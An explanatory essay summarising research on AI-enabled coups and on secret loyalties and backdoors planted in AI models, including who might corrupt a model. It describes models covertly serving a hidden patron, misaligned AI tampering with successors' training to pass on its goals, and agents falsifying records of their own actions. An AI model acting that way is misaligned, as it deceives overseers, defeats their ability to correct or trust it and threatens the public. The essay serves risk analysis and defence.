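People who already hold office start with territory, staff and some legitimacy. In *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue that AI could let a small group of such people, or even one person, seize a state. Until now, seizing a state has required soldiers to obey and officials to keep working. In August 1991 the plotters against the Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev included the defence minister and the head of the KGB, but their coup collapsed within three days, after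 troops failed to storm the Russian parliament. If machines had replaced those troops, there might have been nobody to refuse.

One of three dangers that Davidson and colleagues describe is a workforce of AI systems openly loyal to a leader. If a president replaces soldiers and officials with AI that obeys the president personally, the people who might have refused an illegal order are gone. The president would not need to replace the whole army, because coups have succeeded with a few battalions when other units did not intervene.

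Another danger is that an AI system might appear to serve an institution while secretly serving whoever built or altered it. If many ministries and army units use the same model, a hidden loyalty in that model could affect all of them.

The remaining danger is that the leaders of an AI company or government project might, for a time, have exclusive access to AI far better than anyone else's, especially if AI were speeding up their research. They could use it to plan strategy, hack rivals, design weapons or influence the public before others caught up.

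The argument is much weaker for rebels. A president can buy AI for the army openly, with public money, while a rebel leader has to hide every computer. A supplier can cut off a rebel group, but a government may be able to force the supplier to continue, and the head of an AI company controls the supply directly. An AI system trained to follow the chain of command is also less likely to refuse orders from an office-holder, because they look legitimate.

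Coups are also much shorter than rebellions, so plotters may need their AI to obey for only a few days, while rebels need theirs to work for years. About half of the coup attempts worldwide between 1950 and 2010 succeeded (227 of 457; Powell and Thyne 2011), while only a quarter of the Ugandan rebel groups became viable. This comparison overstates the relative success of coups, because the count leaves out plots that governments broke up before anyone acted.

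One objection is that armies and ministries would have to hand over a great deal of power to AI systems before this became possible, and that their rivals would see it happening. Legislatures and courts could insist on human approval for the use of force. Davidson and colleagues recommend training AI systems to refuse to help with coups, checking them for hidden loyalties and giving several institutions access to the most powerful capabilities. These measures could work, but they are meant to restrain some of the people who would have to adopt them. The danger is greatest if leaders automate these institutions faster than anyone can write and enforce the rules.

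### Who might corrupt a model, and why

Secret loyalties would be especially hard to guard against, because a compromised model could behave normally for months. Banerjee and Aarne (2026), in *AI Integrity*, assess who might try to create one. They distinguish a secret loyalty, in which the model works for a hidden patron across many situations, from a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears only in response to a particular signal.

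Banerjee and Aarne consider foreign states the most likely to corrupt an AI model. States have money, skilled hackers and much to gain if a rival's army or civil service relies on a corrupted model, though they risk retaliation if the rival catches them. Insiders at AI companies come next, and their motives might include ideology, a grievance or recruitment by a foreign intelligence service. Banerjee and Aarne are particularly worried about executives, who can override security rules, give a business reason for unusual access and influence any investigation. Junior researchers attract less attention and work directly with the model.

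Terrorist groups might try to corrupt a model to spread their views or disable military systems, but they have less money and skill, so they are less likely to succeed. Ordinary criminals have little reason to try, since ransomware and data theft pay better. Banerjee and Aarne also include misaligned AI systems, which might tamper with the training of their successors to pass on their own goals. This would let an AI coalition pass on its purpose as well as its files.

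This ranking is based on judgement rather than a count of cases, but it too suggests that people inside powerful institutions have a large advantage over rebels. Banerjee and Aarne thought that the models they assessed could not yet scheme for a patron, but expected this to change soon. Some of the July agents tried to falsify the records of their own actions, so AI agents now have at least part of the necessary skill.

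A hidden loyalty is also risky for the patron. Copies of a model share it, so a single discovery could expose all of them, and the patron cannot test the model's obedience very often without leaving evidence. Rebels who download an open-weight model risk using one that is secretly loyal to someone else. They cannot test its loyalty through hardship, as they might test a recruit's, and few rebel groups have anyone who could examine its weights.
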